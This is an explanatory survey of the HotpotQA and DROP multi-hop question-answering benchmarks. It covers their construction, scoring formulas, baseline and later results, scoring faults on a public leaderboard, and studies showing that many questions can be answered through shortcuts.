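Systems on HotpotQA can receive three pairs of scores. One pair is exact match and F1 for the answer. Another applies the same two measures to the supporting facts, counting sentences instead of words. The third pair combines the two tasks. For joint F1, Yang and colleagues multiply the precisions together and the recalls together, then apply the usual formula:

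P(joint) = P(answer) × P(support)

R(joint) = R(answer) × R(support)

Joint F1 = 2 × P(joint) × R(joint) ÷ (P(joint) + R(joint))

Joint exact match is 1 only if the answer and the set of sentences are both exactly right.

The Mother Love Bone question has five marked sentences. Suppose a system answers "the band Malfunkshun" and chooses three of them: those identifying Malfunkshun's album, describing its singer Andrew Wood, and reporting Wood's death just before "Apple" was due out. After the scoring program drops "the", one of the answer's two remaining words is in the reference, so answer precision is 1/2 and answer recall is 1. Support precision is 1 and support recall is 3/5. Joint precision is therefore 1/2, joint recall is 3/5, and joint F1 is 2 × 1/2 × 3/5 ÷ (1/2 + 3/5), or about 0.55. Joint exact match is 0.

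Yet this system has the right answer and enough evidence for it. It loses credit for an extra word and for omitting two sentences that a reader doesn't need, one about the band forming in Seattle and one about Wood's personality. The score for supporting facts measures agreement with the sentences one worker marked, and people disagree more about which sentences to mark than about answers.

A high joint score also doesn't prove that the system used the sentences it chose to find its answer. In the baseline, separate parts of the network pick the answer and the sentences, and the answer need not depend on the chosen sentences. Two York University entries on the official HotpotQA leaderboard, GAR and GAR-NOSF, answer about equally well but differ widely in how well they choose sentences. In the distractor setting, their answer F1 scores are 71.4 and 71.2, while their joint F1 scores are 64.0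 and 41.4.

### The results in 2018

For their baseline, Yang and colleagues adapted a strong reading model from the SQuAD era to answer yes or no and pick out supporting facts. They also estimated human performance on 1,000 questions from the development and test sets. At least three more workers answered each question, and the question writer's answer counted as the human attempt. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

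| Reader and text | Questions | Answer | Supporting facts | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, ten paragraphs | test set | 59.0 | 66.6 | 41.4 |
| Baseline, searching Wikipedia | test set | 34.4 | 40.7 | 17.9 |
| Baseline, ten paragraphs | sample of 1,000 | 69.0 | 74.7 | 52.4 |
| Baseline, two needed paragraphs only | sample of 1,000 | 74.7 | 90.4 | 68.2 |
| Question's writer | sample of 1,000 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 82.6 |

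The rows for the sample of 1,000 are not comparable with those for the test set. With the same ten paragraphs, the baseline scored ten points higher on the sample, probably because its answer could match any of several people's answers there but only one in the test set. The human score comes from writers who answered their own questions and had worked from just the two needed paragraphs, so the fairest comparison is with the baseline that received only those paragraphs. That baseline identified the supporting facts about as well as the writers did but scored 17 points lower on the answers. Nobody measured how well people would do if they had to search Wikipedia.

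The distractors accounted for only a small part of the difficulty. On the development set, the baseline's answer F1 was 58.3 with all ten paragraphs and 63.6 with only the two needed ones. When Yang and colleagues gave it only the supporting sentences the worker had marked, it reached 67.0, still a third short of a perfect score. Some of that gap must come from the wording of answers, but much of it came from the baseline's difficulty in reading and combining the facts.

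### Why searching hurt bridge questions most

In the open-domain setting, which HotpotQA calls "full wiki", the baseline had to search the first paragraphs of more than five million articles. The program first narrowed these to at most 5,000 that shared words or word pairs with the question. It then ranked them by a standard keyword measure and passed the top ten to the reader. Its scores on the development set fell very unevenly:

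| Answer F1 | Ten paragraphs supplied | Searching Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge questions | 59.1 | 30.4 |
| Comparison questions | 55.1 | 50.7 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the names in the questions. A comparison question usually names both things, so a search for "LostAlone" and "Guster" has a good chance of finding both paragraphs. The basketball question names the Diamond Head Classic but not Buddy Hield. The paragraph on Hield shares hardly any words with the question, so a keyword search can hardly distinguish it from paragraphs on thousands of other basketball players. A person would search for the tournament, read that Hield was its best player, and then search for Hield, but the baseline searched only once, before reading any paragraphs.

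Guessing probably also helped the baseline on comparison questions. A yes-or-no question, or one about which of two named things is older, has only two plausible answers, so a system that has found neither paragraph will still pick the right one fairly often. Bridge questions rarely have so few plausible answers. The small drop on comparison questions therefore doesn't prove that the baseline nearly always found both paragraphs.

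Later systems largely closed the gap between the settings. On the official HotpotQA leaderboard in June 2025, the best entry with supplied paragraphs was Beam Retrieval, from August 2023, with an answer F1 of 85.0 and a joint F1 of 77.5. The best entry that had to search was AISO, from May 2021, with 80.5 and 72.0. These two entries are less than five points apart in answer F1, whereas the 2018 baseline scored about 25 points lower when it had to search. Several of the stronger entries, such as HopRetriever and Step-by-Step Retriever, search in stages, using the text found so far to guide the next search.

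### HotpotQA in 2025 and 2026

There has been little activity on the leaderboard since 2023, but researchers still use HotpotQA heavily. To evaluate a system on the official test sets, they must submit it to the organisers, so most now report results on the development set, whose answers are public. They generally report only the answer scores, not the scores for supporting facts.

Much of this work concerns search agents, language models that can run a search, read the results and search again before answering. *Model What Matters* (2026) uses a common setup, in which the agent gets 7,405 HotpotQA questions and a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with about five million articles. It has at most five turns per question, and each search returns three documents. Repeated searching suits bridge questions, because the agent can find Hield's name in one turn and look him up in the next.

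Researchers also train such agents on HotpotQA by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behavior that earned a high reward. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses all 90,447 questions in the released training set. About a fifth of these come from the easy group, so an agent can often earn its reward using only one paragraph.

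The reward is the F1 score of the final answer, or zero if F1 is below 0.3. *TRACE* (2026) uses nearly the same rule. Neither reward depends on whether the agent found both paragraphs. F1's leniency also affects training, since answering "Michelle Obama" when the correct answer is "Barack Obama" would earn half the full reward.

Exact-match scores for these agents can look poor. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), agents trained in six different ways scored between 41.4% and 46.5% on 512 HotpotQA questions, well above the 2018 baseline's 25.2% but far below the 67.5% that AISO scored on the official test set in 2021. These scores are only loosely comparable because the questions, the copies of Wikipedia and the training all differ. *ARBOR* (2026) uses only 200 HotpotQA questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points either way.

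The scoring method can matter more than any of this. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *SimpleWikiSearch*, gave several language models the same search tools and a copy of Wikipedia from June 2026. On 300 HotpotQA questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 63.4, but a smaller OpenAI model acting as judge accepted 87.7% of its answers. HotpotQA gives only one wording of each answer, so a correct but longer answer gets a lower F1. A similar dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, gives alternative wordings for 84% of its questions.

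Which of two models scores higher can depend on the measure. On all 7,405 questions, the larger of two Qwen3.5 models scored higher on F1 (55.2 against 54.0) but lower according to the judge (69.2% against 70.9%). A judge can make mistakes too, but an F1 in the low sixties is not good evidence that a current model gets a third of the questions wrong.

Some reference answers have also gone out of date. Hield left the Sacramento Kings in 2022, so a system that uses the 2026 Wikipedia should name a different team, and the scoring would count its answer as wrong. Using the 2018 copy of Wikipedia avoids this problem, but a language model may have learned more recent facts in training that can conflict with the old text.

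When the search is easier, current models mostly fail on questions where the answer has been retrieved. Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo (2026), in *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG*, took 500 HotpotQA questions and pooled the ten paragraphs supplied with each into one small collection. Their system searched it using a network of people, places and relations extracted from the text. The retrieved text contained the answer for 90.8% of the questions, and Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, answered 78.0% correctly. About three-quarters of its errors were on questions where the retrieved text contained the answer. Asking the model to rewrite each question as a database query before answering raised its accuracy to 80.2%.

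Zarrinkia and colleagues count an error as a reasoning failure whenever the answer appears somewhere in the retrieved text, which probably overstates the share of errors due to reasoning. The text might include Hield's paragraph, which contains the words "Sacramento Kings", but lack the paragraph about the tournament. The model would then have no good way to connect the question to Hield, and the fault would lie in the search. Their collection was also tiny compared with Wikipedia, so the result doesn't show that finding the second paragraph is no longer a problem in general.

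Other researchers leave out the search. *Where Reasoning Diverges* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models from 2024 to 2026, mostly small, in the distractor setting. When each model reasoned step by step on its own, a judge model accepted between 59.2% and 82.8% of its answers. The best result, 84.6%, came from several copies of a model debating the first point on which their reasoning differed.

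Many of the remaining errors may come from faults in the questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave 250 HotpotQA questions to several leading models and manually inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 66 badly written questions and corrected the reference answers of six others. Many of the faulty reading-comprehension questions they found were so open-ended that nobody could list all the acceptable answers. In the original sample, 91% of the models' errors came from faults in the benchmark.

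On the 184 questions that were left, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors, and 23 of the 24 models and settings tested made four or fewer. To avoid inflating scores by removing questions that were merely difficult, Vendrow and colleagues judged by hand each question that models got wrong and kept the sound ones. They may have missed faulty questions if every model gave the reference answer. Still, the best models of early 2025 had almost no trouble with questions that Yang and colleagues had kept for testing because a 2018 model could not answer them, provided that the question was sound and the text was supplied.

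## DROP: several facts in one passage

Each question in DROP comes with a single passage of about 200 words. Dua and colleagues left out searching and reasoning across documents because they thought systems were still far from understanding one paragraph. A DROP question can therefore need several pieces of evidence only if a piece is defined as a sentence or a span.

DROP stands for "Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs", where discrete reasoning means operations such as adding, counting and sorting. Dua and colleagues included arithmetic mainly to test reading, since a system subtracting one number from another must first work out what each number in the passage refers to.

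### Collecting the questions

Dua and colleagues searched Wikipedia for passages that described a sequence of events and contained many numbers, because early trials showed that it was easiest to write complex questions about these. Summaries of American football games and history articles worked especially well. They also sampled passages on any subject that contained at least twenty numbers. In total they collected about 7,000 passages, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote 96,567 questions about them.

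Each worker received five passages and wrote at least twelve questions about any of them. BiDAF, a reading model from the SQuAD era, tried to answer every question, and workers could submit only those it got wrong. Workers thus learned to avoid easy questions as they wrote, whereas HotpotQA used a model to sort questions by difficulty after they were written.

BiDAF can only copy words from the passage, though, so a worker could beat it by asking for any number that the passage doesn't state. Such a question might require facts from across the passage or only one easy subtraction. For 45% of the training questions, no span of the passage matches the answer. In the development set, about 62% of the answers are numbers.

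At least two more workers answered each development and test question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.81 for numbers and 0.62 for spans, where people can differ over how many words to include.

### Two worked examples

One passage reports that a painting, *Untitled* (1981), sold for $16.3 million, well above its high estimate of $12 million. The question asks how much more it sold for than the $12 million estimate. The calculation uses two numbers:

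- the price, "$16.3 million";
- the estimate, "$12 million".

The answer is 4,300,000. BiDAF found the price but didn't subtract, so it answered "$16.3 million". Both numbers are in the same sentence, so the question needs only one piece of evidence if evidence is counted in sentences. It arguably needs only one span too, because the question gives the estimate and the reader has to find only the price.

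The second example does require gathering facts. A football summary mentions four field goals, which are kicks worth three points each, and the question is "Which kicker kicked the most field goals?" The needed spans are:

- Matt Prater's 43-yard field goal for Denver;
- John Kasay's 39-yard field goal for Carolina;
- Kasay's 44-yard field goal;
- Kasay's 42-yard field goal.

Kasay kicked three field goals and the other kicker kicked one. The first two kicks are described in the same sentence, so the evidence is four spans in three sentences. A reader who missed one of Kasay's kicks would still get the right answer, since two is more than one. If the question had asked how many field goals Kasay kicked, a reader who missed any of the three would have got the wrong number.

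To count field goals, a reader also has to check the whole passage, because a fifth kick in the last sentence could change the answer. For the HotpotQA question about Buddy Hield's team, by contrast, a reader can stop after finding Hield in one paragraph and the team in the other.

### How many spans a question needs

Dua and colleagues marked the spans in the passage that a reader needs to answer each of 350 questions. The questions needed 2.18 spans on average, and 20% needed at least three. The spans were 26 words apart on average, about the length of one long sentence, so many probably lie in the same sentence or in neighbouring ones, though the analysis doesn't count sentences.

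It also doesn't include the share of questions that need only one span, but the other figures limit what that share can be. Let p be the share of questions that need one span, and m the average number of spans for the fifth that need three or more. The rest need two, so:

p + 2(0.8 − p) + 0.2m = 2.18, which gives p = 0.2m − 0.58

If the questions in the top fifth need exactly three spans each, p is 2%. If they average four, p is 22%.

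The paper's own examples include questions that need one span. "What does AFR stand for?" comes with a passage that opens by calling itself an Annual Financial Report. Here is how that question compares with some of the others:

| What the question asks | Spans needed from the passage | Sentences | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AFR stands for | 1 | 1 | none |
| Which of two named men was the professor who helped produce a musical | 1 | 1 | none |
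| How many of an expedition's 150 men were not sick, when 25 were | 1, as the question gives the 150 | 1 | subtraction |
| When a 15-year war that started in 1683 ended | 2 | 1 | addition |
| How many years after his marriage James Douglas inherited a title | 2 | 2 | subtraction |
| Which kicker kicked the most field goals | 4 | 3 | counting and comparing |

Of the six questions in the table, four involve arithmetic or counting, but only the last two need more than one sentence.

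DROP has no equivalent of HotpotQA's supporting facts. *Towards Robust Numerical Question Answering* (2022) notes that DROP's number questions come without reference reasoning steps, which rules out some tests of whether a model followed the correct steps. If the correct answer is 10, a system that reaches it by subtracting the wrong pair of years gets full credit.

### Scoring numbers and lists

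DROP's F1 is zero whenever the numbers in the answer and the reference differ, so answering "13 yards" when the reference is "12 yards" scores 0 instead of the 0.5 that standard word-overlap F1 would give.

About 5% of the development questions have several spans as their answer. One asks for the three villages where people were killed, and the answer is Kavadarci, Negotino and Vatasha. The scoring program matches each predicted span to the most similar reference span, using each span only once, and averages the F1 scores. A system that names only two of the villages scores 2/3.

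### NAQANet and the first results

Reading systems built for SQuAD could only return words from the passage. Dua and colleagues took one of them, QANet, and gave it three more ways to answer. The resulting system, NAQANet, first chooses a type of answer and then the best answer of that type:

- a span of the passage, as before;
- a span of the question, which suits questions that name the possible answers;
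- a count from 0 to 9;
- the result of adding or subtracting numbers in the passage.

For the last type, the network gives every number in the passage a plus sign, a minus sign or a zero, and an ordinary program works out the sum. The passage about James Douglas says that he married before 1543 and inherited his father-in-law's title in 1553. To get the reference answer, NAQANet has to give 1553 a plus, 1543 a minus and every other number a zero, which makes 10. (Strictly, "before 1543" means that the gap was longer than ten years, so the reference answer is slightly wrong.)

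To answer a counting question, NAQANet picks a digit from 0 to 9 using a summary of the whole passage, without marking the events it counts. A correct count of field goals therefore doesn't show that the model found each one.

DROP supplies only the final answer to each question, so the training program searches for every calculation on two numbers that produces this answer and treats them all as correct. If the answer is 10, subtracting any two numbers in the passage that differ by 10 counts as a correct solution, even if those numbers have nothing to do with the question.

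These are the F1 scores on the test set:

| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| QANet without the question | 2.3 |
| QANet without the passage | 8.6 |
| Best system that turned the passage into a table and queried it | 11.5 |
| BiDAF | 27.5 |
| BERT, then the best available reader on SQuAD | 32.7 |
| NAQANet | 47.0 |
| People | 96.4 |

The human score comes from Dua and colleagues themselves, who answered 560 of the questions. They knew exactly what kind of answer the dataset expected, so other readers would probably score somewhat lower.

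BERT scored lower than NAQANet largely because it couldn't return a number that the passage doesn't contain. On development questions whose answer was a single span, BERT had an F1 of 70.1, against NAQANet's 64.6, but on number questions it had only 14.8, against 44.2. Adding only the plus-and-minus method to QANet raised its test score from 28.4 to 43.0, while adding only the counting method raised it to 32.8.

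NAQANet still got more than half of the number questions wrong. An ordinary program does its arithmetic, so the network must have chosen the wrong type of answer, the wrong numbers or the wrong signs. When asked for the year a 15-year war that started in 1683 ended, it answered 1668. It had apparently found both facts but subtracted 15 from 1683 instead of adding it.

### Combining evidence or doing arithmetic

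Researchers disagree about whether to call DROP multi-hop. *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (2022) describes it as a test of "discrete multi-hop reasoning" and uses it alongside HotpotQA. But Dua and colleagues listed multi-step reasoning over several documents among the complications they left out.

Much of this disagreement goes away if each question gets separate labels for combining facts and for arithmetic. Schlegel, Valentino and colleagues (2020) designed such a scheme in *A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards* and applied it to 50 questions from each of six datasets, including DROP and HotpotQA. They label a question "Bridge" if the reader must combine sentences that share a person, date, event or the like. Addition, subtraction, counting and ordering have their own labels, and a question can have several. If the passage states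 the answer outright, the only reasoning label is "Retrieval".

Under this scheme, the question about the painting requires subtraction but no bridge, because its facts are in one sentence. The James Douglas question requires both, because a reader has to connect two sentences about the same man and then subtract. The AFR question requires retrieval. DROP's overall score averages all three kinds, so measuring how well a system combines facts requires separating the questions by kind first.

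### What later tests found

By 2020, systems designed for DROP had F1 scores of around 80, and some of DROP's designers had doubts about what those scores meant. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), which they wrote with others, identified several patterns that made questions easier than intended. The most common answer to "How many" questions was 2. Questions about the order of events usually followed the order of the passage. Many questions, especially those about subjects other than football, did not require combining steps.

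To see how far systems relied on these patterns, Gardner and colleagues made 947 small changes to DROP questions or their passages. Some changes added a reasoning step, some replaced a word such as "shortest" with its opposite, and others altered the order of events. For example, one original question asks whether the young king Charles went first to Castile or to Barcelona. The passage mentions Castile first, so a system can get the answer from word order without using the dates. Swapping the order of the two places in the text, or their dates, makes this shortcut fail.

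MTMSN, a strong system based on BERT, fell from an F1 of 79.9 on the original test to 54.2 on the altered questions. It scored 67.5 where Gardner and colleagues had added a step, but only 47.3 where they had reordered events. The extra steps made some questions harder, which accounts for part of the overall fall. But reordering adds no step, and the score on those questions is about what a system would get by guessing between two events, so MTMSN seems to have relied heavily on the order of the text.

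Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2021), in *Numerical reasoning in machine reading comprehension tasks*, tested six systems on 6,848 development questions that had numerical answers or asked for a comparison. When they scrambled the words of each question, the systems still had F1 scores of roughly 35 to 60, and NAQANet's score hardly changed. In *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023), scrambling the question again lowered NAQANet's and MTMSN's scores only a little, and their scores remained high even after scrambling the passage.

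This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it may seem. One question is how many years a population took to fall from 10,000 to about 1,100. Even in random order, the words "years" and "population" and the two figures are a good clue to the question's meaning. A system that answers the shuffled question correctly is ignoring word order, but it may still find the two dates in the passage and subtract them.

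In one of two more revealing experiments, Al-Negheimish and colleagues gave the systems only the first few words of each question. With five words, as in "How many years did it", most systems kept about a third of their correct answers. MTMSN's F1 was 30 when the passage contained at most 12 numbers and 17 when it contained more than 23. Fewer numbers make fewer possible sums, so a system is more likely to guess the right one.

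In the other experiment, the systems saw the full question with an unrelated passage. They still had F1 scores of 10 to 17, mostly from comparison questions such as whether there are more households or people in a place. NAQANet kept at least 95% of its correct answers to comparison questions, so it relied almost entirely on the question to choose. MTMSN kept between 56% and 58%, close to the half that a system guessing between two options would keep. Comparison questions make up only 15% of the set, and the systems kept few of their correct numerical answers, so they did need the passage to calculate.

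Language models have since replaced these specialised systems, and their robustness on DROP is less clear. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) replaced benchmark passages with Wikipedia editors' revisions of the same text. Across 13 small and medium-sized language models, accuracy fell by an average of 22.2% of its original level on DROP and 4.7% on HotpotQA.

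The method fits DROP badly, so the result is weak evidence that calculation makes models fragile. Wu and colleagues checked that the reference answers still appeared somewhere in the edited text. That check is sensible when the answer is a name, but a calculated answer such as 10 may appear there by coincidence. If an editor had corrected one of the dates, the right answer would have changed and the check would not have caught it. Part of the 22.2% may therefore come from correct answers to questions whose reference answer had become wrong.

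### The scoring faults of 2023

Language models caused trouble for DROP's scoring program because they write free text instead of returning a marked span. Hugging Face's post *Open LLM Leaderboard* describes the best-known case, which involved the company's public ranking of open models of the same name. Hugging Face added DROP to the ranking in late 2023 and soon noticed that most models had an F1 below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on everything else.

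The first of two faults was in how the program cleaned up answers before comparing them. It converted the reference answer "10" to "10.0", but not a model's "10" if a line break immediately followed it. The two then didn't match, so the model got no credit for a correct answer.

The second fault was that the software stopped a model's answer at the first full stop. A model writing "12.25" was cut off at "12", and no model got a decimal answer right. Better models also lost points because, after giving the answer, they imitated the prompt's format and wrote a new passage until they reached a full stop. The extra words lowered their F1, so some of the strongest models ranked near the bottom.

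When Hugging Face cut the saved answers at the first line break and scored them again, the DROP scores became consistent with the models' other results. This was only a partial fix, because recovering the missing decimals required running the models again. A full correction would have meant rerunning more than half of the examples, so Hugging Face removed DROP from the ranking until someone wrote a new version of the scoring. The software had closely followed the official DROP code, which was written when systems returned only short answers.

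### DROP in 2026

Researchers still use DROP, mostly as one of many quick tests of a new model. *MobileMoE* (2026), which covers models small enough to run on a phone, and *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) list it under "reading". Both papers give the model three solved examples first and report F1.

DROP scores have stopped rising among large models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, compares three base models, which are language models not yet trained as assistants. Given one solved example, they had F1 scores of 88.2, 88.6 and 88.7 on DROP. DeepSeek treats differences of up to 0.3 as ties. From the first model to the last, scores rose from 27.1 to 62.6 on a test of factual recall and from 40.2 to 51.5 on a test with long documents. A newer base model, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), scored 87.9 on DROP.

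These scores are about eight points below the human score of 96.4. Simple arithmetic is unlikely to explain much of the gap, because the same four base models got between 90.8% and 93.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that usually take several steps.

Some of the gap probably comes from flaws in the questions and the scoring. Vendrow and colleagues found problems in up to 30% of the questions they examined from DROP, HotpotQA and a later version of SQuAD. A model also loses points for an acceptable answer that isn't listed, even if it found every fact and calculated correctly.

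## Questions that seem to need two passages but do not

Yang and colleagues (2018) judged that only about 6% of HotpotQA's development and test questions needed just one paragraph. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model that couldn't combine paragraphs scored almost as well on HotpotQA as the best systems of the time. A compositional question has one question inside another. Min and colleagues argued that this wording alone doesn't make a question multi-hop, because that also depends on the text supplied with it.

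### The bonobo question

Their main example is a question about the former name of the animal whose habitat the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala exists to protect. The inner question is which animal the reserve protects, and the outer one is what that animal used to be called. One of the two paragraphs needed says that the Lomako Forest Reserve, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, protects the habitat of bonobo apes. The other gives the bonobo's former name, the pygmy chimpanzee.

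Most of the eight distractors match the words "Réserve Naturelle" in the question. Six describe reserves, parks and islands in France and the French Caribbean, one a wildlife refuge in Louisiana, and one a French commune with fossil beds. They could make the Lomako paragraph hard to pick out, but none is about an animal, so a reader who looks for an animal with a former name will find only the bonobo, without learning what the reserve protects.

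The bonobo paragraph doesn't entail the answer, because it doesn't mention a reserve. It is enough for a safe guess only because the test has a rule that the answer must be somewhere in the ten paragraphs. That rule isn't part of the question, which would need two paragraphs without it.

### A model that reads one paragraph at a time

Min and colleagues built a model on BERT that reads the question with one paragraph at a time. For each of the ten paragraphs, it produces a candidate answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. It then returns the candidate from the paragraph with the lowest no-answer score. Because the model reads each paragraph separately, nothing in the Lomako paragraph can affect how it reads the bonobo paragraph.

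This model had an F1 of 67.1 on the development set. The best score on the official test set in March 2019 was 69.8, less than three points higher. The two sets contain different questions, but the comparison is reasonable because the 2018 baseline scored within a point of 59 on both. The best systems could in principle combine paragraphs, and they may have done so on many questions, but a score in the high sixties was not evidence that they did.

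F1 gives partial credit, and the model can be right by luck when two or three paragraphs contain an answer of the right type, so an F1 of 67.1 doesn't mean that 67% of the questions need only one paragraph. Min and colleagues did not measure how often the model was right by luck.

Cutting each question to five words, starting from the question word, lowered the model's F1 to 52.1, which is more than three-quarters of its original score. The bonobo question, for example, becomes "What is the former name", which still indicates the type of answer needed.

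### People with one paragraph missing

Min and colleagues also tested graduate students in natural language processing on 200 bridge questions. The group that saw all ten paragraphs had an F1 of 87.4. A second group, which saw the paragraph containing the answer and the eight distractors but not the other needed paragraph, had an F1 of 82.1, only about five points lower.

Some of the students' success may have come from what they already knew. Anyone who knows that bonobos live in the Congo, for example, can connect them to a reserve with a Congolese name. The study had no group that answered without any text, so its results don't show how much the students relied on this knowledge and how much on clues in the paragraphs. Either way, a correct answer from these students was poor evidence that they had read both needed paragraphs.

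### Why one paragraph was enough

Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand, taking the distractors into account. They excluded four with wrong or ambiguous answers.

| Kind of bridge question | Share | What the example asks |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 27% | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline was a psychology professor |
| Weak distractors | 35% | The government position of the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell* |
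| Redundant evidence | 26% | The founder of Kaiser Ventures, an industrialist known as the father of modern American shipbuilding |
| Plainly single-hop | 8% | The release date of an album by the band Poison |

The Hefferline question needs both paragraphs because the distractors describe other universities, each with its own city. The Corliss Archer question has the same structure, but only one actress in its ten paragraphs held a government position, so one paragraph is enough to answer it. Wikipedia as a whole includes many such actresses, so the question could need both paragraphs in the open-domain setting.

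The Kaiser Ventures question would not change in that way. The company had one founder, so a paragraph naming him is enough to answer the question, and the description of him as a shipbuilder is not needed. The question resembles the TriviaQA one about Brigham Young, where one of several clues is enough to give the answer.

This classification can be reconciled with Yang and colleagues' estimate of 6%. They asked whether one of the two needed paragraphs was enough to answer a question, and the questions that pass this test are closest to the "plainly single-hop" kind. That kind makes up 8% of bridge questions, and bridge questions make up about four-fifths of the development set, so it accounts for about 6% of the whole set. Weak distractors would not have affected their estimate, because someone who reads only the two needed paragraphs can't see that the other eight contain no rival answer.

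The two teams seem to disagree about redundant evidence. Yang and colleagues counted questions that require "checking several properties" as multi-hop, and some of those probably include a property that nobody needs to check. The definition of a multi-evidence question should accept the question's assumptions, and if we do that, the Kaiser Ventures question needs only one paragraph. The 6% is therefore too low even without considering the distractors.

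### Comparison questions

The single-paragraph model did much worse on most comparison questions. Min and colleagues sorted these with automatic rules:

| Kind of comparison question | Share | Model's F1 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both facts | 45% | 54.5 | Was Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively born first? |
| May need both, depending on the facts | 36% | 56.2 | Are *Hot Rod* and *The Memory of Our People* both magazines? |
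| Needs one fact | 17% | 70.5 | Was Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers from England? |

On the first two kinds, the model did little better than guessing between two answers. This result is also a check on the method, since a model that can't combine paragraphs should fail when the answer depends on two facts.

One fact can be enough to answer no to the question about magazines, as with the question of whether two bands are both from the UK. But the rules also include in this group questions that ask whether two things are the same, such as whether two companies are in the same state. These always need both facts, so some of the 36% belongs in the first group.

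Combining the two classifications gives a rough estimate of how many questions in the whole development set need both paragraphs. If four-fifths of the questions are bridge questions and 27% of those need both paragraphs, such bridge questions make up about 22% of the set. Comparison questions add another 9% to 16%, depending on how many of the middle group need both facts. So only about a third of HotpotQA's questions need both paragraphs in the distractor setting. If every question with weak distractors became multi-hop in the open-domain setting, the share would be about 60% to 65%. These figures rest on one sample of 100 bridge questions, so they could easily be off by several percentage points.

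### Matching words instead of following links

Besides looking for the right type of answer, a system can look for a passage that repeats the question's wording. One HotpotQA question asks which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office in. A reader is meant to learn from the first paragraph that the family is behind The Oberoi Group, then look up the group. But the second paragraph says that The Oberoi Group "is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", which repeats so much of the question that a system can find it without the first paragraph.

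Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, used this example to explain why models did well on a test of single sentences. Their models scored each sentence separately against the question and chose the one most likely to contain the answer. The table shows how often the chosen sentence did contain it:

| Method | WikiHop | HotpotQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
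| Random sentence | 6.5% | 5.4% | 22.1% |
| Simple model | 60.9% | 45.4% | 70.0% |
| Stronger model | 66.1% | 57.2% | 88.0% |

Chen and Durrett concluded that more than half of the questions in WikiHop and HotpotQA don't require multi-hop reasoning. That estimate is probably too high, because finding the right sentence is easier than answering. They acknowledge that a sentence may name several people and that a reader may need another sentence to choose between them. The scores for SQuAD are much higher, which suggests that HotpotQA questions depend more on other sentences, although HotpotQA also has more sentences to choose from.

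WikiHop's lists of possible answers are a further weakness. A model that saw only the question and its list chose correctly 59.7% of the time, while three published systems that also read the documents scored between 56.0% and 64.8%. In one question about a man's employer, only one of the options was an organisation. Welbl and colleagues had removed many questions in which certain documents gave away the answer, but that could not fix a list with only one plausible option.

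Chen and Durrett then turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test with ten options. Without the text, their model chose correctly 68.0% of the time, only two points below the better of two models trained with both the options and the text. They had picked the nine wrong options at random from names in the paragraphs, so many were easy to rule out. Still, the result supports their advice to have systems find answers in the text instead of choosing from a list. They also advised designers to run a sentence-by-sentence model on new datasets to check whether the questions need several sentences.

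In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, Jiang and Bansal (2019) checked 50 bridge questions by hand for the same problem and found it in 26. One asks what title the father of the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel won in a 1992 vote by the IFFHS, an organisation that keeps football statistics. Only one sentence in the ten paragraphs mentions a 1992 IFFHS vote, so a system can answer "World's Best Goalkeeper" without finding out who the father is.

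### Stronger distractors

If weak distractors cause the problem, replacing them with stronger ones should help. Min and colleagues retrieved 50 Wikipedia paragraphs for each question by keyword search and picked the eight that their model rated most likely to contain the answer. Fewer than 10% of these were among the original distractors. With the new distractors, the model's F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8.

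But when they retrained the same model on questions with distractors chosen this way, its F1 rose to 60.1. It still couldn't combine paragraphs, so it must have learned other ways to rule out the new distractors. They also tried using only distractors about the same type of thing as the needed paragraphs, such as people. That lowered the original model's F1 to 40.7, and retraining raised it to 58.4. Some of this success was unavoidable, since no distractor can make a question with redundant evidence need a second paragraph.

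Jiang and Bansal wrote a program to make fake distractors instead of searching for real ones. One question asks for the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier once worked. One paragraph says that Warrier worked for Tata Consultancy Services, and another says that the company is based in Mumbai. The program copied the second paragraph, changed "Mumbai" to "Delhi", and replaced the company's name with "Valencia Street Circuit", the title of another article chosen at random. The fake paragraph describes a technology company in Delhi, so a system needs the paragraph about Warrier to know which company employed him.

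They made four fakes from each paragraph that contained the answer. The table gives exact-match scores for the original HotpotQA baseline, trained with and without the supporting facts:

| Baseline trained on | Original distractors | Fake distractors | Fake distractors, after training with fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 42.3 | 26.7 | 37.7 |
| Answers and supporting facts | 43.1 | 34.0 | 44.7 |

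When the answers-only baseline switched from a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer included text from a fake passage in 96.3% of cases. The score of the baseline also trained to pick out supporting facts fell less, perhaps because it had been trained more on finding the paragraph about Warrier.

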